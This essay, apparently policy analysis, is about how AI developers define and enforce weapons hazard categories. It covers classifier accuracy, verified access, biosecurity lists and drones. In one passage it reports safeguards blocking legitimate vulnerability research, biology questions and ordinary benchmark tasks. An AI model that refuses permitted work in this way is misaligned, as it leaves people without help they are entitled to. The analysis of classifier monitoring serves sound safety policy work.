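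Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity by splitting the category. In mid-2026, it distinguished "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a software flaw, which defenders also do to test their systems. It blocked both by default but let vetted customers apply for access to the second kind. For drones, sorting people into enemies and friends could count as prohibited use, and following a moving person as high risk dual use. This distinction is probably the most useful thing a detailed definition adds, because a general ban only separates what is allowed from what is forbidden.

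### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the best case for a narrow category. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Secrecy had deterred OpenAI, but Anthropic got around it, at least for detection, by having the government do the secret part of the work.

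According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Claude in a secure environment. They then listed signs that separate a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It couldn't show the agency its customers' conversations, so it generated artificial ones, ran them through the classifier, and had the agency check the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

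The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% correctly.

Zero false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test seems to have included few harmless prompts. All three percentages can be true only if roughly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons queries, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if the total was just over 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80. To be confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

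Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that Anthropic had begun using the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic's existing second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

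Anthropic says the classifier has also caught concerning material, but its only example comes from its own staff, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. That is a fair blind test, though the testers weren't trying to pass as reactor engineers.

The company suggests that others could repeat the partnership in different areas of national security, but this would be much harder in robotics. Few people outside government and the nuclear industry need to know how to enrich uranium, whereas farmers, film crews and students all write drone software. An expert can list the warning signs of a nuclear weapon because it needs materials and processes with few other uses, but an armed drone is mostly a normal drone. A single agency has also spent decades deciding which nuclear facts are dangerous, while the obvious government partner for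 drones is the Pentagon, which wants AI companies to help it build drones.

### Ten weapons conversations in ten million

Small error rates matter because weapons work is rare. Suppose customers have ten million conversations with a model, ten of which are weapons work, and a classifier catches 95% of the weapons conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten that are weapons work. These figures are illustrative, since no developer has published real ones for conventional weapons.

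The classifier flags nine or ten of the ten weapons conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Because harmless conversations outnumber the others by a million to one, even this low error rate means that only about one in a thousand flagged conversations involves weapons work. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only declines to answer, the users in those conversations get an annoying refusal. If it closed accounts automatically, it might ban a thousand innocent customers for each weapons maker. A classifier can therefore be accurate enough to block answers even if its flags are useless as evidence against a customer.

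The errors would also be concentrated among a few people. Suppose 20,000 of the ten million conversations are about civilian drone engineering, and half the false alarms come from them. The classifier would then interrupt a quarter of those conversations, while the company could truthfully report an overall error rate of 0.1%.

A company can improve the odds in several ways. The table continues the example with equally illustrative assumptions.

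| Change | Assumption | Weapons conversations found | False alarms left | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 9 or 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Narrower category | Catches 60% of weapons work; wrongly flags 0.001% of the rest | 6 | About 100 | 1 in 18 |
| Account information | A second check clears 99% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones | 8 or 9 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |
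| Verified access | Vetted customers account for 90% of false alarms, and the company exempts them | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 |

A narrower category would target only undisguised military work, such as the Russian team's training footage from Ukraine. It would miss more cases, but a reviewer could check every flag in a day or two. The number of false alarms also depends on how common the subject is. If one conversation in 10,000 touches on nuclear technology, a classifier that wrongly flags 4% of those produces only 40 false alarms in ten million conversations. If one in 100 involves motors, cameras or control software, the same error rate produces 4,000. This is the main statistical argument for naming specific kinds of weapons work rather than running one detector for "weapons".

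Account information helps because a weapons project takes many conversations. If a classifier catches half of these conversations and a project takes five, the classifier has a 97% chance of flagging at least one, provided its errors are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who hides a project's purpose, as the Yemeni cell did, will hide it in every conversation. The company would then have to examine the whole account.

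But companies often know little about their account holders. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. A company that can't tell which country its customers are from is unlikely to know whether they make weapons.

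Privacy commitments further limit account checks. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers keep the stored data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This is a sensible way to catch a rogue employee, but it would work badly if the whole company were building something prohibited.

### The cost to legitimate users

Biology and cybersecurity offer some evidence of how false alarms affect the people wrongly flagged. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun refusing vulnerability research that it had helped with days earlier. One researcher, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume several sessions, and others soon reported the problem too. A sudden change like this is worse than a strict but well-known rule, because people have already built their work around the tool.

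In biology, part of the over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifier to block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, so that it also catches dangerous requests that are slightly disguised. A wider margin blocks more requests from people who have nothing to do with the danger.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a critic's essay, warned that if every new model had Fable 5's original safeguards, people couldn't ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework. The critic was arguing against a policy and imagined the worst version of it. But Anthropic later narrowed the classifier, which suggests the critic was right about the launch version.

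The blocks also affected tasks outside biology and security. In a footnote to its benchmark results, Anthropic disclosed that safeguards had interrupted Fable 5 on tests of ordinary computer use and business workflows, and that the interrupted tasks were scored as zero. The footnote doesn't give the number of tasks affected.

Specialists waited longer for relief. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those working in biology and chemistry still had to use its Opus models. PiunikaWeb's report and the critic's essay are anecdotes, and people whose work goes smoothly don't write about it. Nobody outside the company can compare the disruption to legitimate users with the attacks the safeguards prevented, because Anthropic publishes percentage reductions in false alarms but not the number of people affected.

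### Verified access

The main answer to over-blocking is verified access. Carter and Butchello set out the idea for biology in a paper for the security nonprofit NTI, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI asks applicants to its life sciences programme to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation, and to explain what they want to do.

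Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is the most detailed example. Since October 2026, it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
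| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

The evidence required increases with the danger. An individual shows a passport or similar document. For the middle tier, a firm needs an industry accreditation or something comparable, and a small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic normally keeps data from members' conversations to look for misuse. Even members in the top tier may not use Claude for extortion, physical damage or mass destruction of data.

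A programme like this requires customers to provide evidence beforehand that they have permission to break into a computer system. Reviewers can then look for work that doesn't fit that evidence, instead of guessing from a conversation whether somebody has permission. A general ban can't support such a programme, because customers need a defined field in which to apply.

Giving vetted customers tiered access still leaves problems. Anthropic warns approved customers that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows. Independent researchers can't get the middle tier, however skilled they are. A vetted organisation could also employ someone who misuses the access, which is presumably why the riskier tiers limit the number of users and require background checks.

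Anthropic could probably build a similar programme for drones, with universities and established manufacturers as its first members. But drone engineering has less evidence to check than computer security, which has certificates, public registers of discovered flaws and customarily requires written permission for every test. A pilot's licence shows that somebody may fly a drone, but not why they are writing guidance software. A two-person start-up would have little else to show, and the Russian drone team, with its mostly ordinary freelance accounts, might have been hard to distinguish from one.

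## Whether lists can be kept current

A developer's definition of weapons work may be good this year and out of date the next. Some critics think this problem is inherent to lists, because nobody can name a danger before noticing it, and they would have AI companies do without a list of technologies. Others blame the people who run lists for leaving them unchanged for years, and would let a company keep one if somebody had a duty to update it.

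American rules on risky biology are a good test of this dispute because in fourteen years the government has tried a short list of germs, a longer list, and no list.

### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

In September 2011, a Dutch virologist announced that his team had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had helped fund the work. Six months later, the government published rules for what it calls dual-use research of concern, meaning life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security.

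The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied only to projects that met two conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola, plague or smallpox. It also had to have, or be reasonably likely to have, one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
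- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent from the list.

If a project met both conditions, officials decided whether it was a real concern and, if so, drew up a plan to reduce the risk. They could change the experiments, ask the scientists to leave details out of a publication or, as a last resort, stop the funding.

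Combining two lists kept the workload small, because most scientists could rule out their projects by checking the 15 names. But it also meant that work on an unlisted germ escaped review, whatever a scientist did to it. The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 were never among the 15, so the 2012 policy did not cover a Boston University experiment, disclosed in October 2022, in which researchers combined parts of two COVID-19 strains and tested the result in mice.

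All 15 agents came from the select agents list, a longer legal register of dangerous germs and toxins that officials must review every two years. The 2012 policy set no review date for its own list and was to be updated only "as needed". Eleven years later, the number was still 15 in a White House request for comments (Federal Register, 2023). By then, the government had responded to new worries in other ways, including a funding moratorium in 2014 and a separate framework for pandemic germs in 2017 (Parker, 2023).

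Parker had also helped lead a review of these rules by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of federal advisers. In its draft findings, NSABB (2023) concluded that the dual-use policies had achieved their original aim but reached only "a small fraction" of life sciences research, and called the list-based approach "inherently less adaptive" than the alternatives. The advisers recommended dropping the list of germs but keeping the list of experiments, so that work on any pathogen or toxin would be reviewed if it might produce one of the seven effects.

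The same review contains evidence against blaming lists. Instead of listing pathogens, the 2017 framework covered any that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The advisers found this also too narrow, because it could overlook a pathogen only moderately contagious but very deadly. A general definition can leave out dangerous work just as a list can, and this one had gone uncorrected for five years.

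### A wider list that hardly had a trial

The White House suggested a compromise in 2023. The rules could cover select agents, germs in the two most dangerous of four standard risk groups, or work that requires a high-containment laboratory, rather than every pathogen. Officials or laboratories already had to make these classifications for other reasons, so nobody would have to maintain a separate list.

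The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) adopted much of this idea. It divided risky research into two categories. According to UCLA's guide *Category 1 Research*, the first included all select agents and all germs in the top risk group, among others. A project also had to be likely to produce a dangerous result, such as greater transmissibility, as the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains. Texas Tech University's *Appendix A* says the list was lengthened because more agents could do serious harm if scientists manipulated them in certain ways. The second category had no list and covered work on any pathogen that might create a pathogen with pandemic potential or enhance an existing one.

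The drafters referred to the select agents list, which gave them an easy way to keep their own list current. Officials who added a germ to the select agents list would presumably have added it to the policy's list too. But nobody found out how well this worked. The policy gave universities a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days.

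The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more dangerous by giving it new or stronger abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the activities listed in the order resembled the effects listed in earlier dual-use policies. It adds that the order called for a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. Officials missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months.

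### The rules in force in December 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), describes a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach" and covers any biological agent. The government may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent panel must review it first. The select agent rules remain in force.

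Cobb's (2026) summary for a federation of scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the change in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as replacing several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard".

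Many scientists find the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry about the vague wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear the policy will weaken preparation for outbreaks.

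The critics have the better argument about clarity. A scientist can check whether a germ is on a list, but has to predict whether an experiment might have significant consequences for society. The policy gives examples, including a surge in hospital admissions and losses to farm trade, but they still leave a lot to judgement. A scientist who guesses wrong could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

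The policy is also only partly in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, gives agencies 90 days to set up the review panel and 120 to publish guidance. The guidance was due on 17 November. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes and showed no requirements from NIH. Research that NIH had flagged in 2025 remained on hold.

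### Listing materials and listing activities

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are almost the same as the seven effects from 2012. The new policy removes the exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, though reviewers are asked to weigh medical benefits, and it extends the last item to any extinct agent. The list of experiments has stayed current far better than the list of germs, because new germs can appear at any time but a germ can become more dangerous in only a limited number of ways.

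A list of activities can still go out of date if it describes techniques. NIH's main biosafety guidelines, introduced nearly 50 years ago, apply to recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with rules for all biohazards. The seven effects lasted longer because they describe what happens to the germ, whatever method the scientist uses.

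But a list of activities catches more legitimate work. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, as 虎嗅网 points out. Some of the suspended work on antibodies had no direct connection with a pathogen. The 2012 policy would have exempted tuberculosis research at the first step because the bacterium wasn't one of its 15 agents.

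Scientists also have to classify their own work under the new policy, so officials need a way to find dangerous work that scientists miss. The review panel may randomly audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. NSABB had found that some institutions were already voluntarily reviewing all their pathogen research, at a cost that depended on how much of this research they did.

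Even the 2026 policy names one new technology. A footnote to the first outcome explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. A group of scientists warned in December 2024 that such organisms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Before anyone has built one, the footnote settles whether the policy covers them, though a reader might well have decided that the general wording already did.

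For a weapons policy, drones, satellites and lasers correspond to the germs, while choosing a target or steering something into it corresponds to the experiments. A rule about guiding a weapon to its target covers drones, torpedoes and weapons that haven't been built yet. Anthropic's clause on targeting and fire control already works this way. Naming technologies is more useful for deciding where to assign reviewers, since a company can't closely examine every request that involves steering.

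### How long listing takes

The length of a lag depends on where it is measured from. Each lag in the table runs from the date somebody first had specific evidence of the danger to the date the rule took effect. Such evidence includes a published experiment, an identified sample, a known attack or a formal proposal to governments.

| Danger and list | Start date, and why | In force | Lag in years |
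|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed 1918 flu virus, select agents | October 2005, scientists published the reconstruction | October 2005 | Under 0.1 |
| Contagious bird flu experiments, dual-use policy | September 2011, first public announcement | March 2012 | 0.5 |
| Weapons software, Anthropic's usage policy | December 2025, start of the period covered by its published cases | November 2026 | At most 0.9 |
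| Mirror organisms, US research funding policy | December 2024, scientists' published warning | July 2026 | 1.6 |
| Novichok, chemical weapons schedules | March 2018, the Salisbury poisoning | June 2020 | 2.3 |
| JWH-018, a synthetic cannabis-like drug, temporary US listing | November 2008, first US laboratory identification | March 2011 | 2.3 |
| SARS virus, select agents | April 2003, scientists confirmed the cause of the disease | December 2012 | 9.7 |
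| Blinding lasers, Protocol IV | 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject | July 1998 | About 12 |
| SARS virus, dual-use policy | December 2012, it became a select agent | May 2025 | 12.4 |

Other start dates would greatly change some of these results. If the lag for Novichok were measured from the rumours that the treaty's scientific advisers discussed in 2011, it would be about nine years. States adopted the blinding-laser protocol before anyone had used such a weapon in battle, so its lag could not be measured from a first casualty. The examples all have clear dates and all ended in a rule, so they are a poor basis for an average.

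US officials have updated the select agents list at very different speeds. They added the reconstructed flu virus within about two weeks, by issuing an interim rule that took effect at once and inviting comments afterwards. They took more than nine years to add the SARS virus. Bringing it under the dual-use rules took another twelve, although officials had already judged it dangerous enough for the select agents list and needed no new science.

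Most of the delay therefore came from how officials ran the lists. Wolinetz (2024) rightly told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and that oversight needs to be flexible, but officials had a flexible instrument in 2005 and used it. Even perfect management would leave part of the problem. The flu rule was quick because a scientific paper described exactly what now existed, and no procedure can list something that nobody has noticed. A ban based on purpose can at least cover it until it is listed.

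### Temporary rules and regular reviews

Governments have several ways of shortening the wait.

| Device | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary drug scheduling | An imminent hazard to public safety | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), after notifying the health department | Two years, plus one if permanent listing is under way | Permanent listing, withdrawal or expiry |
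| Drug analogue rule | A drug much like a listed one in structure and effect, intended for people to consume | Prosecutors, then a judge or jury | No time limit | For a given drug, when officials list it by name |
| Export class 0Y521 | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason | The Commerce Department, with the defence and state departments | One year, renewable twice; longer only if the head of BIS finds a national interest | A permanent entry, or expiry |
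| Select agent review | Two years since the last review, or sooner if needed | The health and agriculture departments | An entry has no expiry date | A published rule removes it |

To list a drug permanently, the DEA normally gets a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, weighs eight factors and invites public comment. For a temporary listing, it considers only three, which concern how people are abusing the drug and the risk to public health. It must give 30 days' notice, and courts can't review the temporary order itself. When Congress created this power in 1984, a temporary listing could last one year, with a six-month extension. In 2012, Congress raised those limits to two years and a one-year extension.

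Dealers can respond to a drug's listing by changing the molecule slightly. In February 2018, the DEA therefore temporarily listed all fentanyl-related substances as a class, including ones nobody had made yet. GAO found in 2021 that law enforcement had encountered these substances about 90% less often in the two years from 2018 than in the two years before the listing. China's decision to control the whole class in 2019 may explain part of the fall. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, mainly because of ordinary fentanyl, which had been controlled for decades. The class listing seems to have discouraged new variants without reducing the larger problem of ordinary fentanyl.

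The analogue rule, which dates from 1986, can cover a new drug without a prior decision by the DEA. If a drug is substantially similar in both structure and effect to one on the two strictest schedules, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug when it is intended for human consumption. Sellers tried to avoid meeting that last condition by labelling packets "not for human consumption". The phrase "substantially similar" has caused more trouble. In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado found the rule too vague to apply to one drug, after chemists, including some in the government, disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must also show that defendants knew the drug was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

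This is a useful compromise between a list and a ban on purposes, because known examples help people understand the general rule. But people learn whether the rule covers a given drug only after an arrest and a trial. An AI company could decide much faster and with lower stakes. Its classifier and reviewers could treat a request as weapons work if the product would function much like a weapon already named in the company's policy, and the customer could appeal.

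The export class 0Y521, which BIS created in 2012, lets officials control an item before they have decided where it belongs on the permanent list. BIS used the class for geospatial software, the only item it controlled under section 1758 without international agreement. The entry covered only software with several specific features, including a graphical interface for picking objects out of images. BIS renewed it twice before letting it expire, and nobody seems to have measured what it achieved. The expiry shows that other governments had not agreed to the control, but it doesn't show that the software was harmless.

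According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the health and agriculture departments jointly run the select agents programme. Their regular reviews can remove entries as well as add them. In January 2025, they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock. Removals matter because listing an agent makes research on it more expensive. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the stricter laws of 2001 and 2002. The number of papers grew, helped by a large increase in funding, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much.

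### What a developer could copy

The interim rule is the easiest to adapt. An employee who noticed a new kind of weapons work could open a provisional category within days, with a rough classifier and one person to read what it flagged. The company could then spend a few months deciding whether to keep the category. Anthropic did something similar when it released weapons classifiers it knew were imperfect.

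Provisional measures can stay in place simply because nobody finishes the permanent ones. The fentanyl class listing was originally supposed to last two years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. The suspended biology projects are a worse example, since their scientists have waited about 19 months for rules that the president wanted in four. Before a company starts blocking customers, it should therefore name the person who will make the final decision, and it should keep the provisional block as narrow as the evidence allows.

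Expiry dates put pressure on that person, but they can also end a useful safeguard just because staff were busy. They are safer for exemptions, because if everyone forgets about an exemption, the stricter rule returns. Officials can suspend some select agent rules during a public health emergency, for at most 60 days according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. A developer could likewise put an expiry date on a customer's special access. For a classifier, it would be better if the expiry date required a recorded decision and the classifier kept running until someone made it.

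The 2012 dual-use list had no fixed review, and one would have helped. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, which is long even in biology and would be far too long for AI models. The main argument against relying on reviews is that the SARS virus stayed off the select agents list through several two-year cycles. Staff who must reconsider every entry on schedule may also come to treat the review as paperwork. A short list of questions would be harder to treat that way than a general duty to review. It could cover which weapons appeared in investigations this year, which requests reviewers found hard to classify, and which categories produced almost nothing except false alarms.

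Outside petitions could bring in evidence that the developer doesn't have. American law allows any interested party to ask the DEA to add a drug, remove it or move it to another schedule. But a right to petition does little good without a deadline for a reply. A campaign group asked the government to loosen its controls on marijuana in 1972, and the resulting litigation ended in 1994 with the controls intact. A developer could promise to reply within 60 days to any petition that included specific evidence.

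Petitions would probably lean towards looser rules, because engineers whose requests are blocked complain, while the future victims of an unlisted weapon don't know they will be harmed. Competitors and campaigners might also send more petitions than a small team could read. The company could partly correct for this by inviting outside testers and weapons researchers to propose additions and setting aside time for those proposals.

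When a company removes a category, it should publish its reasons. Federal agencies do this when they remove a pathogen or toxin from the select agent list, and outsiders can dispute the reasoning before the change takes effect. OpenAI never said which criterion persuasion had failed to meet, so critics had to guess what evidence might change its decision.

Weapons makers could learn from a public explanation for removing a category where the company has stopped looking. The company can limit this risk by describing its evidence in general terms and leaving out how its detectors work, and a determined customer could discover a missing block anyway by trying a few requests. A more likely problem is that staff will keep a useless category to avoid defending its removal in public. If they also had to publish reasons for keeping each category, inaction would be equally hard to hide.

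## Drone swarms, counter-satellite weapons and directed energy judged by each view

A developer that had to publish its reasons would need to explain why drone swarms, counter-satellite weapons and directed-energy weapons do or don't have their own hazard categories. The four views give different answers, and much depends on what is stopping an attacker now. A language model can write software and explain how things work, which helps an attacker who lacks software a lot but helps one who lacks a rocket very little.

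### Drones that work together

People use the word "swarm" both for attacks by large numbers of drones and for attacks by drones that communicate with one another. The editor's introduction to Gordon (2026), *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, uses it for attacks by hundreds of drones, and reports that Ukraine sent almost 800 against Russian targets in one attack in August 2026. Such an attack takes factories and launch crews, but the drones don't have to communicate.

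*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports a narrower definition from Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian software company Swarmer. He defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has full information about the others and can make its own decisions. The group therefore has no leader it depends on, and if one drone fails, the others take over its task. Such a swarm needs coordination software, which a model could help to write.

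Swarms in the narrow sense exist, but they are small. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes what analysts considered the first known routine use in combat. A reconnaissance drone mapped the route, and the bomber drones then coordinated with one another to set the time of each strike. Kryzhanivska's newsletter, Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reported groups of three to eight drones, with groups of 25 in development. Early missions overloaded the communications network.

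By spring 2026, Kupriienko was saying that one swarm could include up to 690 drones, but that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more small drones for operations. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's software since April 2024. They develop such systems themselves, and their total doesn't separate coordinated groups from single drones.

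Russia's record with swarms is also mixed. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted swarms since 2021 but never fielded one. Drones of a different Russian model, the V2U, appear to fly in groups of six or seven and recognise one another by markings on their wings, but CSIS infers this from pictures and can't confirm it. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it, and attacked together.

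The most closely documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026, when a single Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station but that its software chose the final target by itself. Investigators believe the drone was looking for propane tanks and failed to get round a building. The Insider calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a system. CSIS also reports civilian casualties from the V2U, so these deaths may only be the first traced in detail.

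Hardware is a fairly low barrier for a small group. Russia's Molniya attack drone began in garage workshops as a foam and plywood aircraft costing about $300. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones came from US companies, despite sanctions. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia product that isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

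That leaves software, where models are improving quickly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier were much worse at improving the software of a drone or missile. The freelance Russian team was already using Claude to write swarm software. But Anthropic points out that some drones already in service carry a separate module that keeps the camera locked on a target. Someone who can buy the module doesn't need a model to write that software.

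A small group could therefore probably coordinate a few armed drones if it could also obtain explosives, but it couldn't copy an attack by 800 drones. Ukraine itself has reportedly planned to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night, but had not carried out the plan by late August.

Coordinated drones also have many civilian uses. Kupriienko lists demining and logistics among the jobs for a swarm, and entertainment companies fly thousands of drones in light shows. A classifier based on the number of drones would flag these shows but miss the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

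### Missiles, jammers and hackers against satellites

Counter-satellite weapons have little in common except their target. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries that are developing them and sorts the weapons into five types. A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from Earth to hit a satellite. A co-orbital weapon is a spacecraft that manoeuvres close to its target. The other three types are electronic warfare, directed energy and cyberattacks.

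The United States, Russia and China have the largest counterspace arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Armed forces had used only non-destructive methods in active conflicts as of 28 February 2026, when the foundation's evidence ends. That finding doesn't cover the later fighting with Iran.

Anti-satellite missiles do the most lasting damage. Tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. A year earlier, Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counted 6,851 pieces, with about 2,920 still in orbit. Allowing for the newly catalogued pieces, about 200 fell out of orbit between the two counts. At that pace the rest would be gone in another 14 years, but they will probably take much longer because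 debris in higher orbits comes down more slowly. Nobody has a practical way to collect thousands of fragments, so this harm is close to what OpenAI calls irremediable, even if it kills no one.

But the attacker needs a rocket that can reach orbit and a way to track the satellite. A state that has both usually has engineers too. Some armed groups, like the cell in Yemen, have rockets and lack programmers, but hitting a satellite is far harder than hitting a city.

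The worst credible attack on satellites would use a nuclear weapon. The foundation's 2025 edition covers Russia's work on a nuclear counter-satellite weapon. Radiation from Starfish Prime, a nuclear test the United States carried out in space in 1962, crippled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Many thousands more satellites are in orbit now. A developer that already has a nuclear hazard category doesn't need another one for this danger, because the nuclear weapon is the hard part of the attack.

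Jamming is at the other extreme. A jammer drowns out a satellite's weak signal, and a spoofer replaces it with a false one. The foundation reports that jamming in Iran has increased greatly and discusses the spoofing of Starlink, the satellite internet service. CSIS's panel announcement *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* lists Russia and Iran among the states that jam and spoof at scale.

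A person can jam navigation signals without help from a state or an AI model. In 2012, a driver using a small plug-in jammer to hide a company truck's movements interfered with a navigation system at Newark airport. The signal returns once the jammer is off, but an aircraft or ship could have an accident before then.

Hackers can interrupt satellite services without damaging a satellite. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a network run by the American company Viasat, but left the satellite unharmed. Ukrainian users lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat had to ship replacement modems.

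A model could help most with this kind of attack, because it is carried out entirely through software. The foundation's 2026 edition describes major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers, communications satellites that don't encrypt their data, and the possibility of attacking satellites through open-source software. A small group could exploit weaknesses like these. Developers already test models for hacking ability and run classifiers to detect hacking, and a flaw in a satellite operator's network resembles a flaw in any other company's.

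Losing navigation signals would probably cost more than losing any single satellite. In 2019, the research institute RTI International estimated that a GPS failure would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. A jammer near one airport would cause only a tiny part of that loss, since GPS depends on about 30 satellites spread around the Earth.

No developer has published a test of whether models can help attack satellites, and none has reported a customer trying to build a weapon for that purpose. The closest case is the Iranian group that asked Google's Gemini about satellite jamming. Civilian companies do much of the work relevant to such weapons. In 2025, China seems to have tested refuelling one satellite from another, which requires one spacecraft to approach the other and hold on to it. Companies that want to repair satellites or remove debris need software for the same manoeuvre.

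### Lasers and microwaves

A high-energy laser heats a small spot on the target until it burns or breaks. The beam has to stay on that spot, usually for several seconds, and cloud or dust weakens it. A high-power microwave weapon sends out a wider pulse that disrupts electronics, so it can disable several drones at once, usually at short range.

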